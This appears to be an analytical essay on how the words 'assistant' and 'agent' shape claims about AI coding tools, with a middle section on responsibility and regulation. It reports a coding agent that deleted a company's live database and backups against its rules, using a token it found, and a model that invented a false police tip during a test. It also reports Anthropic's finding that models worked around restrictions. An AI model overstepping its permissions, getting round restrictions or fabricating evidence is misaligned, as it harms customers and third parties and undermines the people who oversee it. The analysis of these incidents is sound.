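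That part of the disagreement was about what "agent" means. But Karpathy had also tried Claude Code and Codex on his own project, nanochat, and found them "net unhelpful". They did well on boilerplate, the standard code that recurs in thousands of projects, but his code was unusual and they kept misreading it as something more typical. Both products run tools in a loop, which makes them agents by Willison's definition, so he couldn't answer this criticism by pointing to that definition.

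The criticism was soon out of date. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), Karpathy did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents in November, and the reverse in December. He wrote that the tools had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month.

Karpathy had changed his mind about how useful the tools were in his own work, but The Decoder goes too far in calling this a complete reversal. The remarks it quotes don't suggest that anyone could now let the tools work unsupervised, like an employee. Karpathy still advised people to "watch them like a hawk" when the code matters. He complained that the models build on wrong assumptions without checking them and don't ask for clarification, and he compared their mistakes to those of a hasty junior developer.

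Marcus seriously doubted that language models would ever be a good enough basis for agents, a claim that doesn't depend on the definition of "agent". The tools that won Karpathy over are built on language models, which counts against that claim, though a tool that needs watching isn't yet reliable in Marcus's sense. His exception for "very narrow use cases" is harder to test. If programming is narrow, his prediction easily held through 2025, but few of the many people who write software for a living would call it narrow.

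### What "wrote" means

In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic stated that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. This is a share of code, but someone who thinks of agents as workers might take it to mean that Claude had replaced nine tenths of the company's engineers. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrected a post that had made a similar mistake with an earlier figure, presenting a share of code as a share of engineers.

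That earlier figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which explains how the company counted. As of May 2026, Anthropic could attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into production. Its leaders had put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because the attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated. Months earlier, Boris Cherny had put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%" (Fortune, 2026). Differences in what people counted could explain much of the gap between these figures, so the rise from 80% to 90% is meaningful only if Anthropic counted the same code both times.

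None of these figures measures who made the decisions. Suppose the programmer with the empty-search bug finds the faulty function herself and tells Claude exactly which check to add. Claude writes 100% of the fix, just as it would if she only described the crash and left Claude to find the cause. The figure would also be 100% if a scheduled run fixed the bug overnight and merged the change with nobody involved.

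Engineers who write only a tenth of their code are not necessarily ten times as productive. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the gain at roughly tenfold, but adds that a company usually needs just as many engineers as before. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of her time writing code and the rest on planning, review and meetings. If Claude takes over nine tenths of the writing without taking any of her time, she saves 36% of her week and gets through the same work about 1.6 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.64). A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also guessed at a gain of less than twofold, reasoning that AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

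Measuring output instead of time saved gives a higher estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, standard economic models would all imply that a researcher's output had more than doubled. Others at METR disagree, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The October filing put code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level. Unless Anthropic changed how it counts, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and engineers' usefulness seems unlikely to have risen that much.

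In August, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how quickly the models were improving, rather than how quickly researchers work. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

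Claude's share of the code can rise without people writing less. If an engineer merged eight times as much code as was typical in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times the typical 2024 amount, though not all of that remainder is handwritten. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to such shares because having AI changes what work a company does. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they increased Claude's share without replacing work people would have done.

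### What "led" means

"Led" is closer to a claim about autonomy. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a regular measure of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the measure uses Epoch AI's scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 4, which Anthropic describes as Claude leading the work, the AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

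Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude judge rated the level of AI use. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was rated as collaboration or higher. None was fully autonomous, but this reflects how Anthropic used Claude, and Claude may have been capable of more.

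The two figures are therefore compatible, because a project can count towards the 90% but not the 26%. This happens when Claude writes nearly all the code while a researcher chooses the experiments and interprets the results.

The 26% is good evidence that these tools can be useful without someone directing every step. It is weaker evidence about the speed of change. Level 4 is a threshold, so if many kinds of task were just below it in the spring, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it within a few months. Claude models also made the ratings, and nobody outside the company has published comparable ratings of the same tasks.

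The definition also doesn't specify how closely people supervise. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Software screens each action before it happens. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Nearly all the human supervision must therefore come from the people who set the tasks.

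### Tools tested alone and people tested with tools

Most benchmarks measure what a system does alone, while field trials measure what a person achieves with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that benchmarks, which make up most of the existing data, may not reflect how much work AI automates in practice. Field trials can be just as misleading when used to judge what a tool could do alone.

In METR's 2025 trial, the best-known example, sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The measured time included writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results, so the slowdown doesn't show that the tools didn't work, although many people took it as proof of that. A tool that gets half its tasks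 right can still slow down a developer who has to read every attempt to find the correct ones.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date. METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, leaned towards a speed-up, but some developers wouldn't take part or held back certain tasks because they didn't want to work without AI. The tasks where AI helped most were probably the most likely to be missing, which would make the tools look less useful than they were.

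The comparison of Copilot with OpenHands, also from 2025, shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. Chen and colleagues built their tasks from benchmark problems that existing agents hadn't solved, so those agents would have scored close to zero on the originals. When students worked with OpenHands, 60% of their solutions were correct, compared with 25% with Copilot. The students spent much of their effort checking what the agent had done and asking for fixes. The researchers adapted some of the problems, so the contrast with zero isn't exact, but it suggests that an agent that fails on its own can usually succeed with a little human help.

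The saving in the students' own time disappears if the agent's working time is also counted. Correct solutions then took an average of 27.9 minutes with OpenHands, compared with 25.1 with Copilot. Depending on which time is counted, it is accurate to say either that the agent halved the students' effort or that it saved no time. The students rated OpenHands as more competent than a human programmer, but many would still rather have used Copilot, and 55% said they understood Copilot's output better.

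### Two ways to get it wrong

Readers can't learn much about a product from whether it is called an assistant or an agent. Anthropic's June study of expertise calls Claude Code an agent and, a few sentences later, describes its use as AI coding assistance. Either word can mislead readers who treat it as a measure of capability.

One mistake is to call a tool an assistant and conclude that it can't do much. Anthropic came close to this in its February 2026 risk report, where it in effect assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company. According to a review by METR, Anthropic decided that the model couldn't easily do this, relying mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff, and inferred that the risk from the model automating research was very low. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people are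 bad at answering such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it fully automated the work.

The opposite mistake is to call a tool autonomous and leave out what people contributed. In one Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But saying that AI outperforms human researchers would omit that people chose a problem with a measurable answer and wrote the scoring rubric, and that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

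The choice of test cases can hide human skill too. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic reports both results and warns against treating the first as a fair contest, but others could easily quote only the 64%.

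Individual developers also sometimes leave their own work out of their estimates. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* describes a senior engineer who estimated that Claude Code had cut a week's task to two days. Features he generated this way later crashed his company's product twice, and he went back to writing most of his code by hand. He admitted that careful review is easy to skip when everyone is trying to go faster. His estimate evidently didn't include enough checking, so it understated the time the task required.

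Newport concludes that handing all code production to AI isn't currently sustainable. He bases this on one engineer's story and similar complaints he has heard, but some readers who replied have had AI-written products running for months without unusual trouble. The story is a good reason to count review time when measuring how long a task takes, but it isn't much evidence about how often unreviewed code fails.

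### What a capability claim should state

A claim about what a coding tool can do should identify the system, including the model and harness, and describe the task and how it was chosen. It should also include the tool's permissions, what people contributed before, during and after the work, and how the result was checked. Then it should give a success rate.

Readers can understand Chen and colleagues' result even if they disagree about whether OpenHands, the coding tool in the study, was an agent. In spring 2025, students new to coding agents used OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on problems adapted from ones that agents had failed to solve. The tool could edit files, run commands and browse the web without approval for each step. The students had 40 minutes to give it instructions and ask for corrections. The researchers compared the final code with the task description and judged 60%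 of the solutions correct.

"Claude fixed the bug" doesn't show how much the programmer contributed. She may have typed one request and merged the result, or she may have rejected three attempts and explained the return code twice. If someone offers the fix as evidence that the tool needs no supervision, the programmer should have given no help after the initial request, and any success rate should count the attempts she rejected.

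## How the definition changes claims about safety and responsibility

"Claude deleted the database" and "Claude fixed the bug" both leave out what the person asked for, what the tool had permission to do and who could have stopped it. People often fill in these details with assumptions that come from their word for the tool. Someone who calls it an assistant may reason that a person is in charge, so the only risk is that the person misuses it. If they call it an agent, they may blame the tool because they reason that it was the one that acted.

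Two incidents from 2026 are a good test of both arguments. In each, someone gave an AI tool a harmless task, and the tool did something nobody wanted.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026 its coding tool, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The tool was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When a login credential didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used the token, which works like a password for programs, to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data.

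Nobody had asked for a deletion. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions to the model and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and all of it disappeared within nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

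Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gives the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave access to everything in his account. Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Someone who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but this safeguard didn't cover commands from other programs, which took effect immediately.

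Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands from programs. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* interprets Railway's post as admitting some blame, which seems fair.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean programming forum, notes that the cases arose during ordinary work such as searching the web and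 filling in forms, not during hacking exercises.

In the best-known case, an automated test in July had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first learned of the tip from Anthropic in October. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them.

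This case doesn't look like persistence, because Claude wasn't working around a ban on sending forms. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account of Claude's instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A careful person would have realised without a rule that inventing evidence in a murder case was wrong, much as a careful contributor notices requirements that a bug report leaves out.

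### What each word would have led people to expect

If "assistant" means that a person directs and checks each step, then calling Cursor an assistant implies that it would delete something only if Crane requested or approved it. His account doesn't mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. If it was, somebody presumably clicked "allow" on a command they hadn't understood. If it wasn't, nobody was checking the steps, and Cursor wasn't an assistant under this definition. In both cases, the tool chose a dangerous action while pursuing a harmless goal, so looking for a user with bad intentions would have missed the danger.

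Misuse is still a risk. If someone tells a coding tool to break into a bank, they have chosen the goal and the method, so it makes sense to focus on that person. But other things can go wrong even when a person is in charge.

That conclusion can also distort safety testing. Feng and colleagues point out that several AI companies' safety frameworks use a model's ability to complete certain tasks alone, such as earning money, as a sign of danger. An agent that needs approval would fail such a test and might look safer than one that can act without it. But if approval takes only one click, the two agents pose similar risks.

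The word "agent" would have been a more useful warning, at least in the sense of a model that controls its own steps. Someone who expects the model to choose the steps has a reason to ask what the worst available step is. Asking this might have led PocketOS to check what its tokens could do, and Anthropic to check which forms its test could send.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The model did select the deletion, but it doesn't follow that the tool is to blame or that a better model is the only remedy. Railway's system would have treated the same command from an ordinary script the same way, so a faulty script could have caused the same loss, and a 48-hour delay protects against both.

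The tool's "confession" also encouraged people to treat the tool as the culprit. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such text doesn't show an understanding of the consequences. The confession is reasonable evidence that the rules were in the model's instructions, since it quotes one of them. It is much weaker evidence of why the model deleted the volume, because the model wrote it afterwards in reply to someone who wanted an explanation.

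### Ronacher's argument against the word

Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the web framework Flask, thinks that people should stop calling these tools agents because the word helps them avoid responsibility. He uses the tools every day and finds them "astonishingly useful", so he isn't arguing that they are incapable. His argument in *Clanker* (Ronacher, 2026), published in May, has roughly five steps:

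1. In everyday use, an agent acts on someone else's behalf, makes decisions and can be blamed for them.
2. A coding tool is a language model with a harness, a prompt, some tools and a loop.
3. A machine of this kind can't be responsible for anything. Whoever uses it is.
4. The agency therefore lies with the person and the organisation that deployed the tool. If it opens a pull request, they opened it, and if it deletes their database, they were at fault.
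5. Calling the tool an agent makes it easier to move the blame onto the machine, so people should use a colder word.

He prefers the word "clanker", an insult for robots. He acknowledges that other people use it in racist jokes, and says he would stop using it if it no longer marked the boundary between people and machines.

Few people would dispute his description of the tools, and he has good reason to say that they can't be responsible, since a coding tool has no money to compensate anyone and no job or licence to lose. The weak point is the fourth step, which assumes that agency and responsibility must belong to the same entity.

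There are three separate questions about responsibility. The first is what caused the outcome, meaning what made a difference to whether it happened. The tool's command caused the deletion, but so did the powerful token and the missing delay. The second is who or what chose the action. The model did, in the modest sense that a chess program chooses a move, because it selected the deletion when it could have stopped and asked. The third is who is answerable, meaning who owes other people an explanation, a repair or compensation. PocketOS's customers could demand these from PocketOS, and perhaps from Railway, but not from Cursor's model.

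In ordinary life, people are often responsible for choices they didn't make. A dog chooses whom to bite, but its owner pays the medical bills. Someone who submits AI-written code to the Linux kernel is responsible for every line, including lines they didn't write or think of.

Ronacher can therefore keep his conclusion about responsibility and still accept that the model chose the action. He would do better to say both, because describing every action as the user's hides the model's part in it. "Crane deleted his own database" poorly describes what Crane decided, and the next user wouldn't learn from it that a tool might take a drastic step nobody requested.

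Being answerable also differs from being at fault, which implies having done something wrong. Ronacher writes that if the tool drops your database, "you were" at fault, but at PocketOS "you" could refer to several parties. PocketOS left a token where the tool could find it and had no recent backup it could restore by itself. Railway issued a token with far more power than its purpose required. Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and Anthropic trained the model. Ronacher does say elsewhere in the essay that the people who designed, marketed or negligently used a system may have done wrong. For coding tools, though, his main example is a person who accepts and commits faulty code. That example fits a bug in a pull request well, but when a deletion takes effect before anyone has seen it, nobody has accepted it.

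Responsibility for the false tip is easier to assign. Anthropic trained the model, wrote its instructions and ran the test, so the company is responsible whichever of those went wrong.

### "Agent" in law

Ronacher's everyday definition of "agent" leaves out half of what lawyers mean by the word. In common-law countries, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. An estate agent or a company's buyer can create obligations for the principal, who often has to pay for harm that the agent does in the course of the work. The human agent may have to pay too. So calling someone an agent usually adds a responsible party, and the principal remains responsible as well.

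Software doesn't fit this definition, because a program can't agree to anything or owe anyone a duty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even when the program malfunctions in unexpected ways. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, does define an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person's review. But its official commentary describes such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. American lawyers have therefore been able to call software an agent for over 25 years without concluding that the software is responsible.

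*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent court cases follow the same pattern. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court allowed a claim that Workday, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the company, not its software. In November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. That case, which is still undecided, could show how much responsibility belongs to a developer.

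Blycha and colleagues argue that a company has a weak defence if it says it couldn't have predicted what its agent would do, because courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Published incidents also make each kind of harm easier to foresee. After the PocketOS incident, it would be hard for a company that lets a coding tool delete live data to claim that nobody could have foreseen a mistaken deletion.

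Blycha and colleagues still see a "legal attribution gap", because when agents from several organisations interact, it may be very difficult to trace which person or company authorised a harmful act. They want to close the gap with a registry that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, and their paper promotes their own design for one. The difficulty they describe is mostly about evidence and speed, so it gives courts no reason to start holding the software responsible.

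### Whom people blame

Ronacher's last step is a psychological claim that experiments can test. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave British and American volunteers short stories in which a user and an AI system contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. The volunteers rated how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

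In the main comparison, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first, the user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts. In the second, the user only told it to make money, and the AI chose hacking as the method. In the third, the AI also chose the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence.

| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
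|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user most when the user had chosen the method, although the AI carried out the hacking in every version. When the AI chose the method, blame did not differ significantly according to whether it had also chosen the goal. The PocketOS case resembles the middle row, since Crane's company set an ordinary task and the model chose to delete the volume. These results suggest that many people would blame the tool more than its user, which fits the headlines about a rogue agent.

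Another experiment reversed the roles, so the AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack the accounts. The volunteers rated the human's blame for the hacking at 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it did the hacking. People seem to think that an AI can deserve blame, but less than a person who makes the same choice.

When a story also included the developer, who had released the AI without testing its security, volunteers rated the developer as a major cause. Their ratings of the user fell, but their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This counts against the idea that nobody can be blamed for harm caused by an autonomous system, since the volunteers readily assigned some blame to a company further removed from the harm.

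The experiment most relevant to Ronacher split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When the user set only the goal, blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. Ronacher lists the parts of coding tools to keep attention on the people who use them, but this might have the opposite effect, because each extra part gives people something else to blame. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two figures come from separate experiments whose volunteers differed in age.

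None of the experiments tested whether calling the tool an "agent" rather than an "assistant" changes how people assign blame. That would require telling the same story twice, once with each word. The results do show that blame depends heavily on who chose the method, which people can tell from the facts whatever the tool is called. The ratings came from people judging an invented bank robbery in which they had no stake. Carro and Lagnado offer them as a description of how people judge, and a common judgement can still be a bad basis for deciding who should pay.

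### Tool AI and agent AI

The idea of making AI safer by keeping it a tool is older than coding agents. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool AI", which works out an answer and shows it to a person, from an "agent AI", which acts on the answer itself. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but leaves the driving to the user, who can ignore the route if it looks wrong. Karnofsky thought that people worried about dangerous AI had paid too little attention to tool AI.

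In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen replied that tools would lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that a person who has to approve every decision is slow and expensive, so companies that let the AI act will outcompete those that don't. The second is that acting makes an AI more capable, because it can choose which information to gather and which experiments to run instead of working with whatever a person provides.

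Coding tools have so far developed much as Branwen predicted, and Anthropic introduced auto mode partly to spare users the permission prompts. His second reason also holds up, because a model that can run the tests can fix its own mistakes.

But Branwen's argument is about what people will build and buy, not what is safe, and the pressure he describes doesn't affect every safeguard equally. Users want to stop approving each step because it takes up their time. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent, or a token that can only manage web addresses, barely inconveniences them, so safeguards like these are much more likely to survive competition.

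Karnofsky's distinction is also less stable than it looked in 2012. Claude Code in Manual mode comes close to his tool AI when it edits files, but the user can turn it into an agent by changing one setting. Even if she doesn't, the protection Manual mode offers depends on her reading the edits it proposes.

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, made a stronger proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that risks to people grow as users give systems more control, and that people should always keep some control. In one of their examples, from 1980, American computers falsely reported a large Soviet missile attack, and people averted a disaster by checking the warning against other systems.

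The PocketOS deletion supports their general point, since a person who had to confirm it might well have stopped it. But the harm depended at least as much on what the tool could reach. If its token had only let it manage web addresses, the tool could have acted just as freely and the deletion would still have failed. When an agent searches overnight for a formal proof in an isolated container, a proof checker will reject its mistakes, so a ban would seem to protect no one.

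The proposal is also hard to apply to coding tools. Mitchell and colleagues rate a system as fully autonomous, the top of their scale, if its model creates and runs new code. Nearly every coding agent does this, including those that require approval before each command. If a ban instead depended on the lack of human control, it would apply to a tool when its user turned off the approval prompts and stop applying when she turned them back on.

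### What rules could depend on

The European Union's AI Act mostly avoids this problem. It defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which is broad enough to include coding tools with or without permission prompts. The Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't define agents separately. Its strictest general duties apply to high-risk systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is for, such as sorting job applications. Those duties, which aren't in force yet, will require human oversight suited to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A system's autonomy therefore affects how much oversight it needs but doesn't determine whether the law covers it.

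Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A developer would submit the agent to an independent body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, along with evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A change to the tools or the environment, such as adding a tool that can manipulate a database, could invalidate the certificate.

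At PocketOS that change happened mid-task. Nobody gave Cursor a tool for deleting databases, but once it found the token, it could delete one. A certificate based on the tools PocketOS thought it had provided would have been out of date within seconds, and nobody would have known to renew it. The testing body would have needed to examine every credential the agent could reach, and those credentials vary from one customer's computer to the next. Certificates could still work where someone controls the whole environment.

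Microsoft is taking another approach by drafting a code of conduct to shape how its own models behave. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

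This is the opposite of what Anthropic calls persistence, so a model that reliably followed the code would have avoided most of the behaviour in the October report. It might still have sent the false tip, because no rule prohibited submitting forms. Anthropic accepts that clearer limits might have prevented some of its incidents, but points out that users give vague tasks every day. A written rule also works only when the model obeys it. Cursor's model had an instruction not to run destructive commands, and Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". He wants the systems that receive commands to enforce the rules.

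A rule could instead depend on what a tool can do without approval and whether someone can undo it. For example, it might forbid any program from permanently deleting live data unless a person confirms the deletion through a separate channel or has time to reverse it. That rule would have covered PocketOS whether people called Cursor an assistant, an agent or a script. It would also rarely interrupt anyone if Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of its API customers' tool calls were irreversible roughly holds for other tools.

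A rule based on permissions works well only if somebody knows what the permissions are. Crane didn't know that his token could delete volumes, so a rule that relied on his description of it would have failed. Railway did know, or could easily have checked. So it makes sense to hold the company that issues a token responsible for knowing what it can do, and to leave users responsible for where they store it and which tools can read it.

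Reversibility is hard to judge. The PocketOS deletion looked permanent until Railway recovered the data, but by then the rental businesses had spent a Saturday without their records. An action can do lasting harm even if the data is recoverable. The false tip looked trivial by comparison because it was a few sentences in a web form. If it had reached a detective, Anthropic could have retracted it, but could not have given back the time spent on it or undone its effect on the victim's family. A useful rule would have to cover messages to outsiders as well as deletions, and account for the harm that can happen before anyone reverses the action. It would also need to limit how often a tool can act, because a thousand reversible changes may be more than anyone can find and undo.

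Despite these difficulties, permissions and reversibility are better triggers than the word "agent". An engineer can look up what a token allows and test whether a deletion can be undone, while people who agree on every fact about a tool may still disagree about whether it is an agent. Autonomy should remain part of the rule, because a dangerous permission is worse when nobody reviews its use. Blycha and colleagues come close to this when they define an AI agent as a system that selects and takes actions "without a human approving each action". A simpler law would regulate the unapproved action directly. The duty would then apply when a tool can delete a customer's records or write to the police without approval, and it would fall on the people who gave the tool that power.
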